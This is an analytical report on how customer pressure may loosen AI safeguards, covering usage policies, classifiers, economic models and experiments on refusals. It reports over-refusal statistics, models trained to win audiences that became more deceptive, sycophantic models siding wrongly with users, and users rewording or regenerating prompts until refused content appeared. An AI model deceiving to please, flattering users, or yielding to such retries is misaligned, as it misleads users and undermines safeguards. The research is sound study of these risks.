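# Customer demand and the loosening of AI safeguards

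## What AI providers restrict, who buys, and how buyers' wishes reach providers

AI providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train general-purpose models, sell access to them, and limit how customers can use them. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as a contract clause, a behavior trained into the model, an automatic filter or a delay for testing. Safeguards inconvenience customers when a model refuses a harmless question, a filter stops a job halfway, or a release comes weeks late. Buyers complain about all of these, and some switch to a competitor.

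Pressure from customers may gradually weaken safeguards. But a provider can satisfy a complaining customer without allowing anything dangerous, and it can loosen a safeguard for reasons unrelated to customers.

### Four layers of restriction

The outermost layer is the usage policy, which sets out by contract what customers may do with a model, regardless of what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Such a rule works only if the provider can detect a breach and is willing to cut the customer off.

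Providers build trained refusals into a model by rewarding it during training for declining certain requests. The model then generalizes, imperfectly, to requests it was not trained on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied 21% of the time, fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. The sample mixed recent models with some from 2024, so the figure does not describe the newest ones. The opposite error, declining a harmless request, is called over-refusal.

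Providers also use classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block the ones they flag. In the same test, about 2% of prompts returned an error because a separate filter had blocked them. Some providers reroute flagged requests instead of blocking them. For example, flagged biology questions to Claude Fable 5 go to a less capable model, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls a "fallback".

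The last layer comes before release, when a provider can test a model, bring in outsiders to test it, and then hold it back or open it only to some customers. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the nonprofit METR among its outside evaluators. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In an example of staged access, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model without some of those filters.

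Providers combine these layers because none is reliable alone, an approach Bengio and colleagues call "defence-in-depth". News that a provider has loosened one layer is therefore weak evidence about its safeguards as a whole. A contract may permit a new use while the model's trained refusals stay the same, and a provider may pair a more permissive model with a stricter classifier.

### Three kinds of buyer

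A buyer is anyone who pays for a model or chooses it. Consumers use chatbots for free or by subscription, and mostly want quick, useful answers in an agreeable tone. No single consumer is a large enough customer to bargain with a provider.

Companies and developers use models for their own work or build products on them. They want capability too, but they also want confidentiality, affordable prices and predictable behaviour, because a false block stops an automated job partway through. They can account for most of a provider's revenue. PitchBook (2026) put enterprises at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026, with more than 1,000 customers each worth over $1 million a year. Price deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about safety, because a company that leaves a cautious provider may be leaving over price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026),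 a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and the head of a technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

Governments buy for offices, laboratories and armed forces. They tend to hold that the law, not a supplier's policy, should decide how they use a tool. They may also have views on what the model says. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would contract only for models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", as Dai, Lurie and colleagues noted in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Because a government also regulates the companies it buys from, it is hard to separate its wishes as a customer from its power as a state.

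### Four channels from buyer to provider

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when a product or an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Exit hurts the provider at once but doesn't tell it why people left. Complaints give the reason, but a provider can ignore them more easily when the people complaining have nowhere else to go.

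Buyers can express their wishes by leaving, which providers see in cancellations and revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered this a slowdown for a company growing so fast. He listed several possible causes, including Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data, dislike of some of its recent models, an impressive competing model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip. Only the data rules are a safeguard, and the revenue figure is not enough to tell how much of the slowdown they explain.

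Ratings and usage data can weaken safeguards without anyone asking for it. Users mark answers up or down, or pick the better of two, and the provider trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. If users regularly mark refusals down, training on those ratings makes refusals rarer unless the provider corrects for it. The same process can produce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. This training probably reflects consumers' wishes better than companies', at least at Anthropic, which says it has never trained on enterprise customers' data without explicit permission.

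Public benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores, influence buyers before they buy, and safeguards can spoil those scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because its filters interfered with their tests. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A buyer who ranks models by such results may pass over a cautious model without ever having seen it refuse a request.

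Large customers can also negotiate directly with providers and obtain substantial changes, as a dispute over data storage shows. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days. It argued that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each conversation separately would miss it. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to work with. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the outcome of talks with more than 100 of them, including the largest US banks. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, Anthropic's automated monitoring looks for signs of misuse, and alerts go to the customer's staff, without an Anthropic employee having to review them. According to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos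 and Fable model use* (2026), enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by November 2026.

These customers used voice, and it worked. It is less clear whether this weakened the safeguard. The monitoring survives, and a bank has good reason to act on an alert if a thief has stolen its credentials, but less reason if its own conduct is the problem. Anthropic also promised eligible customers that it would retain none of their data until the new system was ready, which by its own reasoning left a gap in what it could detect. The customers were not typical either, since Help Net Security, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, called them a self-selected group of large buyers. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own, so competition may have mattered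 as much as the talks.

### Three claims to test

The statement that customer demand makes AI less safe combines three claims: buyers prefer fewer restrictions, providers respond to that preference, and their response makes the model less safe. Each can be true even if the next is false.

Complaints about a safeguard are weak evidence that buyers prefer looser models. The banks in the data dispute objected to who held the logs and who read them, and Anthropic reports that customers generally understood the value of retention. Consumers may also dislike how a model refuses more than the refusal itself. In research that Li and colleagues review, people found a brief denial more frustrating and less useful than one that gave a reason or offered an alternative. Better evidence would come from choices between models that match in capability and price and differ only in their restrictions. If buyers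 took the looser model, or paid more for it, that would support the claim. The claim would fail if they took the stricter one, or if they stopped objecting once the provider explained the refusal.

Outsiders can detect when providers loosen restrictions, but it is harder to establish whether customer demand was the reason. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records when they refuse. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. However, politics, fear of lawsuits and better technology can all change a refusal rate. OpenAI had announced a turn towards "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after a change of US administration. Some refusals also increased, and GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially in August 2025.

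The claim that buyers caused a safeguard to loosen is more plausible if the provider loosened it after they complained, in the area they complained about, and competitors whose customers were content did not do the same. Internal records giving the reason would be stronger evidence. Loosening that came before any complaint would count against the claim, as would providers regularly tightening safeguards even when this made the product worse for customers. Such tightening does happen. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it accepted a cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding work.

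The claim about safety should not be taken for granted, because even a classifier with a low error rate can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks everything above a cut-off. It catches 9 of the 10 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 1%. Because harmless requests are so much more common, 100 of the 109 blocked requests are false alarms. Other filters have the same problem. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), a 1% false-alarm rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human reviewers, and a 1.5% rate sends 750.

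Customers protest, and the provider wants to cut the false alarms from 100 to 20. It can loosen the cut-off, so that only requests with higher scores count as dangerous. Some of the truly dangerous requests will have middling scores, and these now get through. Or it can retrain the classifier to tell the two kinds apart more accurately. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Version | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests let through |
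|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Same classifier, looser cut-off | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Retrained classifier | 20 | 9 | 1 |

Loosening the cut-off and retraining each spare 80 honest customers a false block, so those customers notice no difference between the two. The total number of blocks is also similar, at 26 with the looser cut-off and 29 with retraining. But the looser cut-off lets through four times as many dangerous requests as before, while retraining lets through no more. It is therefore impossible to tell from a falling refusal rate or customer satisfaction alone whether a model has become less safe.

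Retraining of this sort has worked in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas an earlier one had refused 0.38%. It also held up best of all the versions the team tested, over more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. Part of the gain came from checking in two stages. The first check uses little compute, examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate check. Because the first check doesn't block anything itself, it can be oversensitive without causing harmless requests to be refused outright.

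Still, the provider can choose how to use a better classifier. It could have kept the old number of false alarms and caught more of the dangerous requests. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off to produce a refusal rate of 0.1% on a collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how much protection the system gave. If a company picks that rate by asking what its customers will tolerate, demand has influenced the design, even when the new system is safer than the old one.

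Settling the claim about safety requires two error rates, measured before and after the change: the share of dangerous requests that succeed and the share of harmless ones that are refused. The claim gains support if more dangerous requests succeed afterwards, and loses it if the number stays level or falls. Comparisons between models show that one rate can differ greatly while the other barely changes. In a test of biological sequences in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins, a difference small enough to be chance, but only 7% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage with either. Sales and complaints would not reliably reveal that Opus refuses more toxins than Haiku, because much of the harm from a missed toxin would fall on people who neither buy nor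 sell the model, which economists call an externality.

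## What economic models predict about buyers and safety

A buyer who makes no mistake can still choose the product that is worse overall, because buyers don't pay for externalities, such as the harm a missed toxin does to outsiders.

Suppose two AI models have the same price. Model A is worth 100 to the buyer. Model B refuses more often and is worth 95. Both sometimes cause harm. The table gives each model's expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

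| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 100 | 95 |
| Expected harm to the buyer | 2 | 1 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 20 | 5 |
| Net value to the buyer | 98 | 94 |
| Net value to everyone | 78 | 89 |

The buyer picks A and is 4 better off than with B. Outsiders are 15 worse off, so the buyer and outsiders together are 11 worse off. The buyer did consider safety, but counted only the harms to itself, the 2 and the 1.

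If the buyer is liable for all of outsiders' losses, A is worth 78 to the buyer and B is worth 89, so the buyer switches to B. The result is the same if the provider is liable and raises its prices to match, by 20 for A and 5 for B. But victims may recover only part of their losses. If they recover a quarter, A is worth 93 and B is worth 92.75, so the buyer goes back to A. The buyer chooses B only if victims recover more than 4/15 of their losses, or about 27%. Even without liability, a buyer will choose B if they give outsiders' losses more than about 27% of the weight they give their own. Laboratory markets in which trades harm outsiders can test whether people give them that much weight.

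Victims cannot recover damages unless they can trace the harm to someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a record of what an AI system decided and did as a precondition for any liability rule. It argues that the problem grows with agents, AI systems that take actions such as placing orders. An agent may place forty wrong orders before anyone checks, and the effects can reach the vendor, competitors and workers who depend on the part it ordered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is a system that produces sexual images of people without their consent, where the harm falls on the victims and not the developer.

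### When customers pay for accidents

The example takes the two AI models as given. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much a provider and its customers would spend to make a model safer. One provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then suffers a loss of reputation or pays a penalty. Only the agencies bear these costs directly. The decisions come in this order:

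1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and compete for the same customers.

A firm's cost per unit sold is c = a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety training data behind the firm's model, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the extra cost at n = 1, and β measures how quickly more data lowers the cost. With the invented values a = 40 cents, b = 8 cents and β = 0.5, the cost is 48 cents at n = 1, 44 at n = 4, 42 at n = 16 and 41 at n = 64. Each time the firm quadruples its data, it saves half as much per unit as the time before, but the added data costs more. The firm stops adding data when another batch would cost more than it saves.

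Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step and finds that each firm has a target for n. The firm adds the difference between that target and the value of the provider's training. If the target is 16 and the provider's training is worth 6 to the firm, the firm adds 10. The provider's data is worth less than the firm's own data because it isn't tailored to the firm's work.

Competition raises this target above the level that would be most profitable for the industry as a whole. An agency that cuts its accident costs can sell more bookings, partly by taking customers from rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, so each agency spends more on safety than it would if they all decided together. Under Tsoy's formulas, each firm's target is about 2.4 times the level that maximises joint profit when β = 0.5 and there are five firms whose products are close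 substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer, because it also leaves each firm with fewer sales over which to recover the cost of training. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about a quarter.

The provider earns money from safety only through higher fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what its work is worth to customers. If extra safety training would cost the provider $6 million and save five firms $2 million each, the industry would gain $4 million. But if the provider captures only half of the $10 million in savings, it would lose $1 million, so it doesn't do the training. The firms would be better off covering that loss, but none of them offers to, because the provider commits its money before the fee talks begin and each firm then negotiates alone.

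The effect on safety depends on how the firms respond. If they make up the shortfall themselves to meet their own targets, the final products are as safe as before, but five firms pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. If the firms rely entirely on the provider, its shortfall makes the products less safe. Tsoy also finds that the provider won't necessarily underinvest, because competing firms value cost savings more than the industry as a whole does, which pushes fees up. A flat subscription gives the provider a stronger incentive to invest than a fee per unit of text does.

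In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable too. Splitting an existing liability between the provider and its customers changes only the fees, as in the two-model example, where it made no difference who paid as long as one of them did. Adding new liability raises safety if more training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces the business's profits, and the parties may spend less on safety.

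Tsoy's results support the view that buyers discipline providers, but only for a limited class of harms. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors that become predictably less common as training data grows. An agency can learn what bad answers about refunds cost it after seeing a hundred of them, but it has no such record for a pandemic engineered with a model's help, and most of the damage from one would not appear in its accounts.

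Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful. The balance between safety and usefulness is already set at the point that costs the firms least, and training only brings the model closer to that point. If firms don't face penalties or lose reputation over outsiders' losses, the cheapest point may look like model A in the earlier example. More spending would then make A more reliable rather than move the firms to B.

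### Weak rules and less careful rivals

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar chain with one provider and one company that adapts the provider's model for a particular use. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, so the market rewards safety by assumption. The provider first raises safety to some level, and the adapter then adds to it. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the amount of safety it adds, and the two share the revenue.

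With an equal revenue split and no regulation, the provider and the adapter each contribute 0.25 to safety, so the product ends at 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the adapter, but not the provider, to ensure that the product reaches 0.49, slightly below its current level. The provider can now contribute nothing, because the adapter will do all the work needed to comply and still make a tiny profit. The provider loses a little revenue but saves its whole safety budget, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the product's safety falls to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety further. By the same formulas, a floor of 0.38 lowers it to 0.38.

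Regulating both companies has the opposite effect. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1, the product ends at 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than the 0.1875 it earned without rules. Both would have liked this outcome from the start, but without a rule, the adapter would do less than it promised once the provider had spent its money. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

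Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. How the customer firm responds to the provider is particularly important. Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed total level of safety, so a legal minimum below that level changes nothing. In the other model, the adapter adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so the total depends on the provider. A bank with its own safety standards is probably more like Tsoy's firms, while a small developer that adds little to someone else's model is probably more like the adapter.

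Safety is profitable in both of these models, at least up to a point. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a market where a company can lose customers by making its model safer. An established company competes with a new one, and all users choose whichever model performs best. Safety matters only because a company whose model breaks too many safety rules suffers reputational damage. The established company faces a stricter limit on violations because regulators and the public watch it more closely.

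Each company decides how much of its training data to label for performance and how much for safety. The two goals partly conflict, so the established company gives up some performance to stay within its safety limit. A new company with a looser limit gives up less, so it can win users with less data, even against a competitor with unlimited data. If the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer has to collect only about 8 times as much. This result applies to data sets in a middle range and uses a figure for language models from earlier research.

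The newcomer's advantage shrinks when the two companies could reach similar performance with unlimited data. Halving the gap between those two performance levels multiplies the data the newcomer needs by roughly eight or more. The advantage also shrinks when safety and performance conflict less, as happens when a provider retrains a classifier to block fewer harmless requests without missing any more of the dangerous ones.

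Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom for safety", but they assume the customer behaviour that would drive it. They also examine whether the newcomer can enter the market, not whether it survives. It may grow, attract the same scrutiny as its rival and have to tighten its safeguards. Their result does show that safety can suffer if buyers choose on performance alone, even if they don't want unsafe products.

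### Training a model to win an audience

These models are algebraic and rest on assumptions about what buyers want. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained language models to win over an audience and measured what else changed. The language models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions for each item. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different personal profiles, who each chose the version they preferred.

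El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choices. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. They did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used GPT-4o to check the new messages for false claims and other problems. The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

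| Task and model | Win rate | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a trained model reported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Nobody had rewarded the models for lying, but the simulated customers liked specific, confident claims and could not tell which were true.

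The percentages in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic than these figures. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 products tested. Deception in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which is much harder to dismiss. But Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so posts can gain popularity without becoming more deceptive.

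The study's main weakness is its simulated audience. El and Zou tested only the Llama sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but it doesn't show how customers would react to being deceived. A real customer can return the watch case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may recognise false claims and penalise them.

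When El and Zou replaced the personal profiles with simple demographic data such as age and income, the gains in popularity remained, but only some of the harms did. Misleading sales pitches still rose by 18% on average, and populist rhetoric, which they also count as a harm, rose by 19%. Election disinformation showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also compared the trained models with an untrained model rather than one trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself.

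### When buyers reward safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. It considered how market demand, liability law and regulation can each make safe products profitable, and why each may fall short. The models above suggest that demand makes safe products profitable under three conditions: buyers must bear the harm, be able to judge how safe a product is before or soon after they buy it, and be able to switch to a safer one.

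Travel agencies in Tsoy's market meet the first two conditions. They bear the losses from bad answers and know how large those losses are, so they spend on safety and will pay the provider a higher fee for it. In the two-model example, the buyer knows how dangerous each model is but bears little of the harm. El and Zou's simulated customers would be hurt by a false pitch, but they choose it because they can't see that it is false. Liability would help when buyers bear too little of the harm, and product testing or honest labelling would help when they can't recognise false claims.

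Buyers would bear some of the harm from a catastrophe such as a pandemic, but each buyer's share would be tiny. If the 20 units of outside harm from model A fell evenly on a million people, including the buyer, the buyer would lose 0.00002 and still prefer A for its extra usefulness. Liability can't fully correct this either, because a provider can't pay more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. A government that buys AI for a whole country has more reason to care about the harm, because it is responsible for many of the people who would suffer.

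Buyers also can't judge catastrophic risk from experience. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over ten years, the first has a 99.0% chance of causing no catastrophe and the second has a 99.9% chance, so customers would almost certainly see no difference. Tests before release can provide evidence before a disaster happens, but a provider that delays a release to run them risks losing market share to a less cautious one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

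Of the conditions, buyers of AI are most likely to meet the one that they can switch providers, but switching offers little protection here. A company that moves to a safer provider is still exposed to what other people do with the more dangerous model. If buyers can switch easily but neither bear the risk nor see it, they will tend to move to the more useful model, even when it is more useful because its provider took less care.

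## What experiments show about refusals, flattery and harm to outsiders

In the economic models, buyers want a capable AI model and care little about outsiders. Researchers have studied what people want from a chatbot by recording their reactions to refusals and flattery. Economists have studied how much buyers care about outsiders by running small laboratory markets in which a purchase takes money from a stranger.

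### Whether people leave after a refusal

Users who are refused asked for different things from users who get an answer, so comparing the two groups directly is misleading. A provider could avoid this problem by answering a random half of the requests it normally refuses, but it would be giving answers it considers dangerous.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead relied on chance variation in chatbots' replies. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In the logs Kireyev studied, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the requests were identical, the refusal is the likely cause if the refused users behave differently afterwards.

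The logs come from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which recorded conversations on free research websites between 2023 and 2025. Kireyev took 354,127 conversations with 15 models and analysed those whose opening prompt OpenAI's moderation tool rated at least slightly risky. Kireyev then measured whether the user wrote again after the model's first reply.

Exact duplicates are too rare to support the whole analysis, so the main estimate uses all the risky conversations. It combines predictions of how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to write again, both based on the prompt's text and risk score. The method is designed to work if either prediction is accurate, provided that no hidden factor affects both refusals and users' behaviour. The correction can be large. Users of Koala-13b, a small open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write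 again after a refusal, but the correction reduced the gap to 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to stop early even when the model answers.

Four of the models appear in two sets of logs, so Kireyev had 19 estimates, 13 of which met the study's standard of precision. In the table, "general" WildChat logs are a sample of ordinary traffic, from which Kireyev analysed only the risky prompts. The "risky" logs are a larger collection of risky prompts.

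| Model | Logs | Change in users who write again (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
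| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

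In the top seven rows the interval excludes zero, so refusals made users measurably less likely to continue. The losses range from about 3 to 17 percentage points. By Kireyev's figures, they amount to between 24% and 51% of the users who would have continued after an answer. On GPT-4o's risky logs, for example, only about 10% of the refused users would have written again after an answer, so a loss of 2.9 points is more than a quarter of them.

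The other six estimates are compatible with no effect, but some are imprecise. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini rules out a loss of more than about 0.7 points, while the one for GPT-4o mini on the risky logs includes a loss of 11.5 points. Llama-13b is the only model in the table without any chat or safety training, and Kireyev suggests that users may react mainly to refusals by safety-trained models. One model is weak evidence for this, and Llama-13b showed a small loss of 2.4 points when Kireyev relabelled the refusals with a different classifier. All of the seven significant losses except Vicuna-13b's held up under the same check.

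Users of GPT-3.5 Turbo seem to have written more after a refusal because they were trying again. After a refusal, 41% of their messages were empty, which made the model produce a new reply. In the conversations Kireyev spot-checked, that reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. When Kireyev compared only different users with each other, the apparent gain fell from 8.2 points to 1.9.

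Users often persisted elsewhere too. Across the 13 sets of conversations, 58% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. A user who writes again may therefore still be annoyed, so the losses in the table probably understate how much refusals displease people. The retries also suggest that some refusals only delay determined users.

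The method works only when a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, but its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev could not estimate the effect precisely. The results therefore describe borderline requests, not ones that a model always refuses, such as requests for help with a bomb. Borderline requests are still the right ones for studying customer pressure, because they are where providers have the most room to adjust their safeguards.

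The results are harder to apply to today's market. The newest model in the table dates from April 2025, and the people using these websites were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers. The GPT-4 estimates shrink from one release to the next, but their intervals overlap, so the decline may be due to chance. Even GPT-4o's loss differed between its two sets of logs, which suggests that the size of the loss depends on the users as well as the model. Above all, none of these users had a subscription to cancel, and the logs show only when a conversation ended. Someone who gives up on one request may return later that day with another.

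### When users can compare answers

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a visitor types a prompt, sees two models' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, so people apparently mind them less than ethical refusals.

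Ethical refusals won only 8% of comparisons, but they tied another 41% and lost 51%. Ordinary answers tied 31% and lost 33%. Answers that gave an ethical warning but still attempted the task won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, far more often than outright refusals did.

Voters were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly bad. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A provider could remove much of the penalty by refusing fewer harmless requests, but not all of it, because refusals of flagged prompts still lost about four times as often as they won.

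The penalty looks harsher than most of Kireyev's losses, partly because an Arena voter sees the refusal next to another model's attempt, while someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal. Voting for the more compliant model is also easier than changing provider. But votes like these can influence a model through training even if nobody leaves.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena data to estimate how refusals affect which model users choose. Commercial models gave better answers than open models and had larger market shares, but refused more often. Their refusals allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that a uniform refusal policy could shift users back to the commercial models and make the market more concentrated. Their results support the idea that strict providers lose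 some business, although a cautious provider may not want that business.

### How a model refuses

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to play users with harmless or malicious purposes. For example, a participant asking how companies prevent network intrusions might play an IT specialist protecting an employer or a hacker looking for a way in. Each participant rated eight replies, which were of five kinds: a curt refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of information on a safer topic, a general answer without usable detail, and a full answer.

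Participants liked full answers best and curt refusals least, even when they were playing someone malicious. A general answer, which Zheng and colleagues call "partial compliance", lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a curt refusal did. The user's supposed purpose had almost no effect on the ratings overall.

Users may like partial compliance less in practice than these ratings suggest. The reply was designed to be vague, with no indication that anything had been withheld. Participants rated it immediately and never had to use it. A real user who learned that the vagueness was deliberate might feel deceived, and a network engineer with an honest purpose would still not have an answer.

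Zheng and colleagues also tested six automated judges, five of them reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The judges often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusals, and several preferred curt refusals when the user's purpose was malicious. What a model learns in training therefore depends on the provider's choice of scoring system as well as on users' tastes.

People also dislike it when a model admits it cannot answer. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones, and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Refusals did not significantly lower satisfaction with the other answers. But a provider that trained its model on ratings like these would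 reward it for inventing an answer when it had none.

Refusals that included an explanation did better in both experiments, and longer ethical refusals won more often in Pasch's data. A provider can change how it words refusals without answering any additional dangerous requests, and current wording seems to leave room for improvement. Li and colleagues found that most of the 16 models they tested justified refusals on ethical grounds, often by telling users that their request was wrong, though the models commonly suggested a safer alternative. Better wording would not satisfy everyone, since even the best-liked refusal in Zheng and colleagues' experiment scored below a full answer.

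### What users prefer and what flattery does to them

Buyers can want flattery even when it is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of the selected posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

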